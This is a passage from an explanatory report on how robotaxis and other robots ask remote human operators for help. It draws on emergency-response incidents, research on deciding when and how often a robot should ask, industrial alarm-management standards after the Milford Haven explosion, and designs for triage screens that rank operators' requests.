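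The number of calls will probably grow with the fleets. Waymo had just over 100 cars in Austin in August 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a briefing by city staff (Bray, 2025), so Austin got about one call per car in nine months. At that rate, ten times as many cars would lead to three to four calls a day. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco officials gave no figure despite repeated requests from Bloomberg, whose article TTNews republished, and robotaxi companies do not publish their numbers.

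Calls about sleeping passengers also take up 911 dispatchers' time, just as calls about stalled cars do. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, a San Francisco emergency official, worries that anything producing many extra calls can delay help for people in mortal danger. She was talking about cars that stalled in the December blackout.

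### What the companies have changed

Most of the changes Austin's responders have won concern cars at emergency scenes. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, forcing it to take another route. Police and firefighters then spent several minutes trying to wave on four or five more Waymos that were holding up ambulances nearby. Those cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance, according to the Austin Chronicle. City officials said the first blockage did not affect patients' care.

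Waymo has since changed how it keeps cars away from major incidents, and says it now meets or exceeds the city's request for a 1,000-foot exclusion zone lasting at least an hour (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*). This should save crews time, but it doesn't help when a passenger is asleep in a car away from a major incident.

For medical problems, Waymo's passengers can reach support staff through a tablet in the car, and Zoox's cars have an emergency call button, but passengers must be awake to use them. In December 2025 a Waymo detected "unusual activity" on the way to a San Francisco hospital, and the remote assistant who checked on the passenger called 911. The passenger, who was in labour, gave birth in the back seat. The same kind of remote check leads to 911 calls about sleeping passengers, but this case is a reason not to discourage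 assistants from calling.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will also require companies to have licences and emergency response plans. The plan contents that Bray listed in 2025 were about the vehicle: how to contact its support staff, tow it and recognise that it is driving itself. A rule on unresponsive passengers could specify what remote staff must check before they call 911 and what they must tell the dispatcher.

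In the Bloomberg article that TTNews republished, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams, argues that a company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else takes on the responsibility. Charging companies for needless 911 calls would restore some of that incentive. But it could also make them hesitate to call in a real emergency, so it would be safer to base the charge on a company's yearly rate of needless calls than to charge for each one.

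### What happened with burglar alarms

Police have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a burglar alarm goes off, the monitoring company cannot tell from a distance whether anyone has broken in, so it asks the police to look. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide published by the US Justice Department, reported that 94% to 98% of these calls were false. The other 2% to 6% were real, a range that includes Austin's figure for unresponsive passengers.

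Some American cities responded with a policy called verified response, under which police do not attend a burglar alarm until a private guard, a witness or camera footage has confirmed signs of a crime. Salt Lake City introduced this policy in December 2000, and the number of alarm calls its officers attended fell by about 90%. Alarms that a person sets off deliberately, such as a panic button in a shop, did not need verification.

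The rule itself told officers to stop attending most alarms, so a fall of that size is less impressive than it looks. It does show that a city can hand the first check back to the alarm companies and their customers. A count of calls doesn't show whether the city was safer afterwards, because that depends on how many burglars escaped and what officers did with the time they saved. Alarm companies opposed such rules and warned that burglars would take advantage of them.

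Robotaxi companies could not simply copy the policy. An unconscious passenger may die if a roadside worker takes 20 minutes to arrive, whereas the same delay in checking a warehouse may let a thief get away. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff waited more than 20 minutes for Waymo's field team. Any check before a 911 call would have to happen inside the car and take only seconds.

A camera or sensor that showed whether the passenger was breathing would come closest. If it cleared 80 of every 97 sleepers and none of the three passengers who needed a hospital, crews would get 20 calls instead of 100, and 15% of them would be real. It is doubtful that it would clear none of the three, because someone who has had a stroke or taken an overdose may still be breathing. If it wrongly cleared one of them, it would spare crews 80 needless visits but leave a seriously ill passenger in the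 back of a parked car. It would be safer to send a smaller crew, instead of the full heart-attack response, when the passenger is clearly breathing.

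## Teaching robots to ask less often and at better moments

Engineers can prevent some needless requests by changing the software that decides when a robot asks for help. Most research on this comes from laboratories, and in several studies a computer program stood in for the operator.

### When a request is worth sending

A robot should ask for help when the harm that help is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that the robot has a problem it cannot solve alone, H the harm that a good answer would prevent, and c the cost of the operator's time. The rule is then:

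ask if p × H > c

A rule such as "ask after 12 seconds without movement" can't be right everywhere, because the harm from a stuck robot depends on where it stops. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped on a pavement. A check costs 25 cents of an operator's time, and a stuck robot that nobody helps costs the company $10. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the robot is stuck is above 2.5% (0.25 ÷ 10). If the robot has stopped on a railway crossing and the harm would be $5,000, asking is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 20,000.

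This version leaves out the effect on later requests. Suppose each needless request raises the chance that the operator mishandles a later emergency by 1 in 10,000, and that mishandling it costs $5,000. The needless request then does another 50 cents of harm on average. If d stands for that harm, the rule becomes:

ask if p × H > c + (1 − p) × d

On the pavement, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 7.1%. A request from a robot with a 4% chance of being stuck would prevent 40 cents of harm on average and take 25 cents of the operator's time, so it seems to be worth 15 cents. But it also does an average of 48 cents of harm to later requests, which turns the gain into a loss of 33 cents. A robot that leaves this harm out of its calculation asks too often, even though each extra request seems justified by itself.

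At the railway crossing, the threshold rises only to about 1 in 6,700, so the robot would still ask even when it had very little doubt. Penalizing requests for the operator attention they use therefore mainly removes those with little at stake.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for robot operators. The real figure may be close to zero for an operator who answers two requests an hour and much higher for one who answers 60.

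### What one request does to the next

People can become less willing to help a robot that keeps asking, even when it needs the help. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, had 140 people play a computer technician in a virtual office. The technicians had maintenance jobs to do, some under time pressure. A mail robot they passed sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. Depending on the group, it asked in 20% to 100% of recent meetings.

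Participants helped correctly with 29% of requests and ignored 45%. When they were busy, they helped less if the robot asked more often, but how often it asked made no significant difference when they had free time. The robot did need directions, so false alarms can't explain this. But these people were bystanders with their own work to do, whereas answering requests is a remote operator's job.

The researchers then gave the robot a planner that accounted for how helpful each person was, how busy they were and how often the robot had recently asked. The robot asked for help about a sixth less often than robots with simpler planners, and it received more help.

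A request also delays everyone else who is waiting for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, calculated the effect of this delay for software agents that share one human. Each agent can search for a missing piece of information, get on with other work or ask. When the agents ignored the delay their questions caused other agents, they asked too often and searched too little, and the human gave an average of 2.67 answers per group of tasks. When the policy took that delay into account, the average fell to 2.53, close to the 2.55 of the best possible policy. This reduced total cost by 2.3% with four tasks, rising to 12.1% with 48. The human in this model always answers correctly and never tires, so the results cover overload but not alarm fatigue.

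Wang and colleagues also warn against judging an agent by how rarely it asks. An agent with other useful work can do better by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. Similarly, a robotaxi approaching unusual roadworks can ask while it is still moving, instead of stopping first.

Letting agents withdraw questions they have resolved themselves, as Waymo's cars in effect do, can also lead to more questions at a lower total cost. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the chance that the human had to answer rose from 50% to 75%, while the total cost fell from 3.60 to 3.55. But that saving would disappear if each notification cost the human 10% more, so early requests of this kind may be efficient only if they hardly tire operators.

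*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves and takes into account the burden of its questions. The researchers first had 106 people answer a robot's questions, often while doing another task, and rate the workload. They used these ratings to build a model that predicts the burden of the next question from the questions already asked. The robot asks only when its uncertainty about how to pick up a piece of food outweighs that burden.

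In a test with 19 users, a feeding robot that chose when to ask for help had a success rate 26% higher than one that never asked. It increased users' workload 47% less than one that always asked. It mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft, and picked up carrot and melon by itself. The person being fed, not a remote operator, answered the questions, over a few plates of food.

### A policy learned from recorded missions

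In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied a robot that explores unfamiliar ground. A remote operator can help by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to.

The researchers compared a learned policy with two fixed rules. The first is the 12-second rule for reporting that the robot is stuck. The second has the robot report that it is inefficient when the area it has explored has not grown for 10 seconds, which detects a robot that keeps covering the same ground. The researchers had tuned both time limits on practice missions, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

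The learned policy came from offline reinforcement learning, in which software learns from recorded missions, in this case 134 simulated ones, instead of by trial and error on a live robot. At each step, a neural network receives the robot's recent speed, movement and progress, the time since its last alert and a map of nearby obstacles. It estimates the total future reward from asking for help and from carrying on, and the robot does whichever has the higher estimate.

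The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much progress would follow if a person stepped in. Jiang and colleagues call the second prediction "helpfulness", but it doesn't cover whether the operator will respond. Learning to make these predictions serves as extra training that helps the network recognise when asking for help is worthwhile, but the predictions don't trigger alerts directly.

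The reward determines what the policy learns to treat as a good request.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground during a step | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new during a step | −1 |
| It asks, a person steps in and progress follows | 6 to 11, depending on the area gained |
| It asks, a person steps in and no progress follows | −1 |
| It asks, nobody steps in and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
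| It asks, nobody steps in and it stays stuck | +1 |

This scheme does not penalise the robot for taking up the operator's attention. The robot loses a point for a needless request only if the operator does not intervene. If the operator places a waypoint the robot did not need, the request still earns at least 6 points. To check whether the robot would have made the same progress alone, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

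The policy also had little chance to learn about fatigue. Its data on human help came from the earlier tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which each person could step in only once per tunnel and nobody dealt with a long run of requests.

In simulated tests with expert-like help, the robot explored 232 square metres using the learned policy and 199 using the fixed rules. With novice-like help, it explored 217 and 190. A simpler learning method, adapted from the one Banerjee and colleagues used, reached 224 with expert-like help and 206 with novice-like help. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the fixed limits with a learned method, and less from this particular network.

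### Twenty people and a Spot robot

The researchers then tested the policy on a real robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. Twenty people each supervised it outdoors for three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned policy, in random order. Throughout each session, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
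|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Time from alert to recovery (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The increase in explored area is the strongest result. The differences in the number of alerts and in their success rate barely reached statistical significance, and the difference in recovery time fell just short of it. Workload was significantly lower with the learned policy than in either of the other conditions. Trust and rated usefulness did not differ significantly.

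Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of how many alerts of each kind the learned policy removed. The fixed rules produced about 8 successful alerts and 9 unsuccessful ones per session, while the learned policy produced about 6.7 successful alerts and 4 unsuccessful ones. The policy therefore removed about 5 unsuccessful alerts and 1 successful alert per session.

The success rate may overstate the benefit of the learned policy. Jiang and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the operator stepped in and the robot made measurable progress before the next alert. Alerts came about every 35 seconds with the fixed rules and every 56 seconds with the learned policy, which gave the robot more time to make progress. Part of the rise in the success rate from 0.47 to 0.63 could come from this longer interval, a problem that doesn't affect the explored area.

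Alerts can also make an operator's job easier. Participants rated their workload highest when they had no alerts and had to notice every problem themselves. Several said alerts helped most while they were busy with the photographs. Waymo's agents would not get the same benefit, because they don't watch cars between requests.

The trust rating was slightly higher with the fixed rules than with the learned policy, although we might expect it to be lower if the fixed rules had begun to cause distrust. The researchers suggest that people could easily see why an alert had sounded under the fixed rules, since the robot had usually stopped. Air traffic controllers may tolerate some false alerts for a similar reason.

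The experiment provides little evidence about alarm fatigue. The participants were mostly novices, each supervising one robot for ten minutes at a time. The researchers did not stage rare emergencies or test whether people answered more slowly after many alerts. Even the learned policy sent alerts at a rate of 64 an hour, and nobody knows how an operator would respond to them in the seventh hour of a shift.

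### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Another approach starts from the failure rate the user is willing to accept. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot has to decide whether to ask which one the person means.

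The language model lists four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here" and gives each a probability. Beforehand, the researchers collect about 400 example situations, label the correct step in each and note the probability that the model gave it. They then use conformal prediction to set a cut-off that the correct step's probability would exceed in the required share of situations. The robot keeps every option above the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

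For an accepted failure rate ε and N examples, the calculation is:

- score of each example = 1 − probability given to the correct step
- q = the score in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the lowest
- options kept = all those with a probability of at least 1 − q

With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It would ask if the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, but not if they had 0.80 and 0.15. The researchers use a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for chance variation in the examples they collected.

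In tests in an office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks, compared with 81% for a simpler method with almost the same success rate. It completed 76% of tasks, compared with 51% when it never asked. When the researchers tested the method with a less suitable language model and no physical robot, it still met its target for correct plans, but only by asking in 86% of cases. The method's guarantee covers success but doesn't limit the number of requests. The method keeps the average number of options small, but this doesn't necessarily keep requests to a minimum.

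It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the robot asks in a share h of tasks and the operator answers a share e of those requests wrongly, the guaranteed success rate falls to:

1 − ε − h × e

With ε at 15%, if the robot asks for help in 67% of tasks and the operator answers 10% of those requests wrongly, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to about 78%. A stricter target leads to more requests, and if these make the operator more careless, part of the gain disappears. Ren and colleagues leave human error for future work.

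Rare emergencies are a further difficulty because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the guarantee is an average and assumes that new situations resemble the examples. In the imaginary fleet with two emergencies in 1,000 stops, a robot could mishandle both emergencies and still have a 99.8% success rate if it handled everything else correctly. A set of 400 examples might not include any emergencies.

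Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. A second model predicts how far each planned movement will be from what an expert would do, and the arm asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold based on how often whole tasks fail.

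To choose the threshold, they test many candidate values on practice tasks and count the failures for each. They accept a threshold only if it fails so few times that this result would be very unlikely if its true failure rate were the maximum the user allows. Of the accepted thresholds, they pick the one that leads to the fewest requests. Suppose the maximum is 20%, and they test ten thresholds on 200 practice tasks. A threshold with a true failure rate of 20% would fail about 40 times. To keep the chance of accepting any threshold with a failure rate above 20% below 5%, they would accept only those with 25 failures or fewer.

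This comes closer than KnowNo to asking as little as possible. But in one set of simulations the arm still asked at 49% of its decisions, far too often for a remote operator who has other robots to help. The "expert" was another program that always answered. Liu and colleagues also store the expert's corrections for the arm to consult later, and the arm asked less often as they accumulated.

### Sharing a few people across a fleet

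A robot that decides by itself when to ask for help doesn't take account of whether another robot needs the operator more. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of methods for assigning a small number of operators to a large fleet. At each step, software gives every robot a priority score, and free operators go to the robots with the highest scores. An operator stays with a robot for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if an operator is free.

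In the researchers' preferred version, supervisors first help robots that can't continue, then those most uncertain about what to do, then those most likely to fail soon. At first, though, the method leaves failed robots idle while supervisors teach the others, because the software learns from each correction and every robot in the fleet uses what it has learned. That may be efficient in a warehouse, but leaving a robotaxi idle while it blocks an ambulance would be unacceptable.

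The methods aim for a high "return on human effort", which is roughly:

(people ÷ robots) × tasks completed ÷ human time spent helping

In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors that were also computer programs, the preferred version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people, the advantage was small, partly because people can push a block to its target in several equally good ways. A robot that has learned from all of them may be unsure which to choose and request help even though any would work.

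The model assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled, understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. It counts the time they spend helping, but not whether their answers get worse after many requests. A fleet can also improve its score while completing fewer tasks. If it completes 1,000 tasks with 100 hours of help, it scores ten tasks per hour of help, but if it completes 900 with 60 hours, it scores 15. The score doesn't show whether the 100 lost tasks included an emergency.

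In a more recent system, *HELP* (2026), two people typically supervise twelve robots. One stands near the robots, watches them and resets any that have halted. When this person or a predictive model flags a robot as needing help, the other person receives a notification and takes control through a virtual-reality display. Having someone beside the robots should prevent some needless requests, but that would be hard to arrange for cars spread across a city.

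### Whether fewer requests mean more misses

The main objection to all these methods is that a robot that asks less often will sometimes fail to ask when it needs help. Raising the threshold for asking does cause this if nothing else changes, but a better signal of when the robot needs help can avoid it.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the timing of a robot arm's requests for help mattered more than their number. Without help, the arm succeeded in 62.8% of tasks. Success rose only to 65.5% when the arm asked at random for 49% of decisions, but to 72.0% when it asked equally often at moments chosen by the learned signal. Two other ways of choosing the moments led to more requests, at about 59% of decisions, and less success than the learned signal, at 68.1% and 70.2%.

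Giving more weight to the burden of asking for help can still make a robot fail more often. Banerjee and colleagues simulated their feeding robot with different estimates of how burdensome questions are. With the estimate based on people without mobility limitations, it asked about 87% of the foods and succeeded in 67% of attempts. With the higher estimate, based on people with such limitations and on therapists imitating them, it asked about a third of the foods and succeeded in 34% of attempts. The robot succeeded in 73% of attempts when it always asked and 29% when it never asked. These figures come from only three simulation runs per setting.

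The test with the Spot robot doesn't settle the question. The robot explored more ground with fewer alerts, so it can't have missed many problems that stopped it exploring. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their logs don't allow a reliable comparison of different types of failure, so the learned policy could have improved the average while missing one rare and dangerous type. The policy's reward measures new ground explored, so a trapped, overheating robot might ask for help less often if no waypoint was likely to get it moving again.

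Fewer requests could still make a fleet safer if operators handled the remaining ones better. In the imaginary fleet, the software caught 95% of emergencies and operators responded promptly to 60% of flags, so 57% of emergencies got a prompt response. If a new policy caught only 90% of emergencies, operators would have to respond promptly to at least 63.3% of flags to match that. None of these studies measured both the share of emergencies caught and the share of flags answered promptly with the same operators. Jiang and colleagues tested real operators but no emergencies, and the expert in Liu and colleagues' simulations could not get tired.

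Engineers can also reduce the number of messages without making the detector less sensitive. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how a CSIRO-led team did this in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The robots looked for objects such as helmets and backpacks, and an operator checked each detection before submitting it. The team accepted a high false-alarm rate so that the detectors would find enough objects. Software on the robots then tracked where each detected object was, which greatly reduced the number of reports sent to the operator.

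The team tied for the top score, although Robinson and colleagues don't say how many real objects the tracking filtered out. A robotaxi could similarly combine ten reports about the same blocked lane into one request. But it should send a new request if the situation changes, such as when an ambulance arrives behind it.

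## Triage screens and the alarm rules of process plants

Even when robots ask for help less often, they can still all ask at once, and operators then need a screen that helps them choose which request to answer first. Oil refineries and chemical plants have worked on this problem for about three decades, and an explosion at a Welsh refinery shows why.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

An electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven on a Sunday morning, and staff tried to keep part of the plant running. The outlet valve of one vessel had closed, but the control system showed it as open, so liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in and could not drain. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away for burning. The line could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons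 escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded at 1:23 pm, about five hours after the storm.

Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If the two shared them equally, each had less than five seconds to notice, understand and act on an alarm.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes and says it made the operators' response less effective. It also lists inadequate maintenance, the valve wrongly shown as open, control screens without an overview of the process, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion, because the screen would still have shown the valve as open. But the operators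 would have had more time to wonder why the vessel was filling up when its outlet appeared to be open.

HSE's summary describes overload rather than distrust of the alarms. Two people could not have dealt with 25 alarms a minute even if they had believed every one.

### What counts as an alarm

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and an international one, IEC 62682, in 2014. The control-system supplier ABB says the first two profoundly changed how engineers design alarms. The EEMUA guide is still in use, and its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, appeared in 2024.

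The basic rule is that an alarm must require a response. In a practical guide, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) advises plants to present only alarms linked to a corrective action. A message such as "pump stopped" should not be an alarm if the pump was supposed to stop. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse. If they can't have that time, the plant needs automatic protection, just as a robotaxi has to detect a person under its wheels without waiting for a remote operator.

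Many robot requests would fail this test. Waymo's cars send some requests even when they could confidently proceed. If a car would do the same thing with or without an answer, its message belongs in a log. A request to check whether a car's cabin is clean does require action, but the situation isn't abnormal, so a plant engineer would probably put the request on a separate list of routine work.

The rule that every alarm must have a defined response would not have removed the requests that overwhelmed Waymo's agents in the San Francisco blackout. The cars waited at dark signals for an agent's confirmation, so each request had a defined response. Fleet managers would also need to check how often the response changes what the car does, which the rule doesn't cover.

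### How many alarms one operator should get

The guides also set numerical targets. Emerson, another supplier of control systems, gives typical ones, largely taken from EEMUA 191.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
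| Share of alarms with low priority | About 80% | Under 50% |
| Share with medium priority | About 15% | Over 25% |
| Share with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage. IChemE gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and treats the flood as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two limits prevents a plant with around ten alarms every ten minutes from repeatedly going in and out of flood. A robot could use two limits in the same way. If it reported low battery at 15% and cleared the report only above 20%, a reading that wavered between 14% and 16% would produce one request instead of dozens.

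The Milford Haven operators each had about 125 alarms per ten minutes, more than 12 times the threshold for an alarm flood in IChemE's example.

The limits on high-priority alarms exist because a priority label becomes less useful when too many alarms carry it. Suppose an operator has 100 requests waiting that take 20 seconds each, and one is an emergency with a high-priority label. If five requests have that label, the operator will on average deal with two others before the emergency, which will wait 40 seconds. If 27 have it, the operator will on average deal with 13 others first, and the emergency will wait 4 minutes 20 seconds.

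Plants often exceed the limit. In a dissertation on alarm data from two companies, Hills found that the companies tended to label too many alarms high priority, averaging five to six times the standard's share. With a target of 5%, that would be 25% to 30% of all alarms. The same inflation is likely in robot fleets, because an engineer may be blamed for an accident after rating an alarm too low, but rating it too high only adds a little to everyone's work.

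The target rates are harder to apply to robots, because a plant alarm can take much longer to handle than a robot's request. Jiang and colleagues' Spot robot sent 64 alerts an hour even with its learned policy, more than five times the plant target. But 12 plant alarms that each take five minutes to diagnose would fill an operator's hour, while 12 robot requests of 20 seconds each would take four minutes. A fleet that copied the plant target would need far more operators than the work requires, and they would have little to do for most of the shift.

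### Whether the plant rules work

The targets came more from experience than from experiments. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that they are based largely on what the companies on the standards committees had found practical. The committees say an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, while ABB lists a stricter goal of under one every ten minutes.

According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an industry consortium called the Center for Operator Performance paid Louisiana State University to test the alarm-rate figures. In the first study, students ran a simulated pipeline at five different alarm rates. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) found that the students handled alarms severely worse between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. This fits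 the flood limit of ten.

Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes in one-hour sessions and found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms. The 25 participants were pipeline and refinery operators, according to the conference paper by Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011). An operator gets an alarm every 24 seconds at the lower of those two rates and every 20 seconds at the higher. If each alarm took a little over 20 seconds to handle, a queue would start to form between the two rates, so the result looks more like overload than fatigue. One-hour sessions would not show whether operators could keep up such a pace for a whole shift.

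Plants themselves often miss the targets. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies vs. Alarm rate* (2010) found that operators' actual workloads differed from the standards, and recommended reviewing the standards further.

Alarm management can reduce the number of alarms, but it is less clear whether it makes a plant safer in an emergency. Chemical Processing remarked in an article on another of the consortium's studies that the methods rested on "faith rather than proven results". Twenty years after Milford Haven, Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries through alarm summary display*, still described flooding as a significant problem and wrote that alarm lists did not fully support operators when a plant was in trouble.

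A robot company therefore has good reason to adopt the rule that every alarm needs a response, because that follows from what alarms are for, but much less reason to adopt the number 12.

### Five requests and two emergencies

A triage screen can rank requests by how severe the harm would be and how soon it would happen. The second part depends on the time left and on how long the operator's work will take:

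latest start = time until harm − time needed to fix the problem

If a train will reach a robot in five minutes and moving the robot takes three, the operator must start within two minutes. Among requests of similar severity, the one with the earliest deadline for starting should usually go first. If that deadline has passed, the operator can no longer fix the problem in time, but may still be able to warn someone, such as the railway.

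Suppose one operator receives five requests in quick succession, A to E. The software labels C urgent and the others minor, but it has not detected the ambulance stuck behind the robotaxi that sent E.

| Request | Work needed (minutes) | Harm begins after (minutes) | Finished, in arrival order | Finished, ranked by the software's labels | Finished, if E had the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
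| A: delivery robot unsure about a kerb | 2 | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| B: robotaxi unsure which lane the cones close | 1 | – | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| C: delivery robot on a railway crossing | 3 | 5 | 6 (late) | 3 | 3 |
| D: robotaxi asking whether its cabin is empty | 1 | – | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| E: stopped robotaxi blocking an ambulance | 2 | 6 | 9 (late) | 9 (late) | 5 |

An operator who answers requests in arrival order is late for both emergencies. Ranking the requests by label gets the operator to the robot on the crossing in time, but the ambulance waits nine minutes either way. If E had the right label, the operator would deal with both emergencies in time.

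Ranking can also lengthen the wait for a mislabelled emergency. Suppose two more urgent flags arrive in the third minute, both false, and each takes a minute to check. The ranked queue puts them ahead of E, whereas arrival order would put them behind it, so the operator finishes with E after 11 minutes instead of nine. A steady supply of false urgent flags could keep E waiting much longer.

Designers sometimes propose raising a request's rank as it waits. This limits the delay, but it would not have helped the ambulance, because A, B and D had been waiting just as long.

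A quick first look would have worked better. Glancing at each of the five requests for ten seconds would take 50 seconds. If the operator spotted the ambulance, they would then finish C after 3 minutes 50 seconds and E after 5 minutes 50 seconds, both just in time. But with 50 requests waiting, a first look would take more than eight minutes, so it suits short queues or teams in which one person does only first looks. The operator also needs a camera view that shows what is behind the car.

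The pipeline studies provide a rare test of sorting by priority with people at the screen. One screen listed alarms by arrival time, with colours for priority, and the other grouped them by priority. Students using the grouped screen acknowledged and answered alarms significantly faster. Working operators were also faster on average with the grouped screen, but the difference was not significant. These experienced operators may have picked out the important colours easily enough from the list sorted by time, although with 25 of them the study could have missed a modest benefit.

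### Suggesting the next robot or choosing it

Once software has a ranking, it can highlight the best choice or make the choice for the operator. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) compared these options in a simulated search mission. An operator had eight minutes to send robots into a building and collect 22 objects. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

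In their first experiment, 16 people worked with two, four, six and eight robots, and scored highest with four to six. With eight, many sent more robots into the building than they could get out. They could have left two robots idle and scored as well as with six, but only three people did. The result suggests that people are poor at deciding how to spread their attention under time pressure, which is the main argument for letting software help.

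The researchers then built a computer model of the mission from those recordings. It calculated which kind of request an operator should answer first in each minute. Operators following this order would not, for example, send in more robots during the last three minutes. The model predicted that they would gain nearly three points.

Twelve new participants operated eight robots in three modes. In the first, they chose the robots themselves. In the second, the software highlighted its suggestions in orange, and in the third, the software chose a robot whenever the operator clicked "Next". The average score was lowest when the software chose, but the differences between modes were not statistically significant.

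One reason is that operators took about 1.6 seconds longer over each robot when the software had chosen it than when they had chosen it themselves, because they had to work out what the robot was doing and why it needed them. Lewis and colleagues had suspected a delay like this in the Pittsburgh rescue experiments but could not confirm it. Waymo's agents never choose their next car, so they presumably lose this time on every request. At 68 requests an hour, the delay would add up to less than two minutes, which is a small loss if the software reliably puts emergencies first.

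Operators rated their workload lowest when the software chose the robot, but eight of the 12 liked that mode least, mainly because they could not go to the robot they wanted. Eight preferred the highlighted suggestions. Their choices agreed with the model about 60% of the time with highlighting, compared with 50% without it, so the highlighting changed their choices only slightly. Some said it had drawn their attention to robots they would otherwise have missed.

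The model was also fragile, which is a problem for fleets because their software changes far more often than the computer in these experiments did. Between the two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, and the average time for a visual search fell from 20 seconds to 15. This made the model's forecast of the scores inaccurate, although its recommended order stayed the same.

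Crandall and colleagues conclude that software should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that dictating brought no benefit in this task. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in score, and none of the requests was an emergency that the software could recognise better than a person.

Guidance also becomes impractical as fleets grow, because a person who can look over eight robots and overrule a suggestion cannot do the same for 3,000 cars. Having a fleet manager rank the requests, as in the control-centre framework described earlier, keeps human judgement in the ranking but adds another queue. If a manager needs ten seconds per request, ranking the 200 requests a minute in the blackout example would take 34 managers. In a surge of that size, software would have to rank most requests, and the managers could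 check only the doubtful ones.

### Choosing an order by calculation

When several requests arrive together, software could in principle compare every order in which to answer them. Five requests can be answered in 120 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Dahiya (2023), in *Route Planning and Operator Allocation in Robot Fleets*, studied a much quicker method for robots that cross a city and travel faster with an operator's help.

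The software first calculates how much travel time each robot would save if it had first choice of the operator's time. It books the operator for the robot that would save the most, removes those minutes from the operator's calendar and repeats the calculation for the remaining robots. With five robots, this takes 15 route calculations. Always taking the best next step tends to work well here because the more robots already have bookings, the less another robot can gain, but it can go badly wrong in some other problems.

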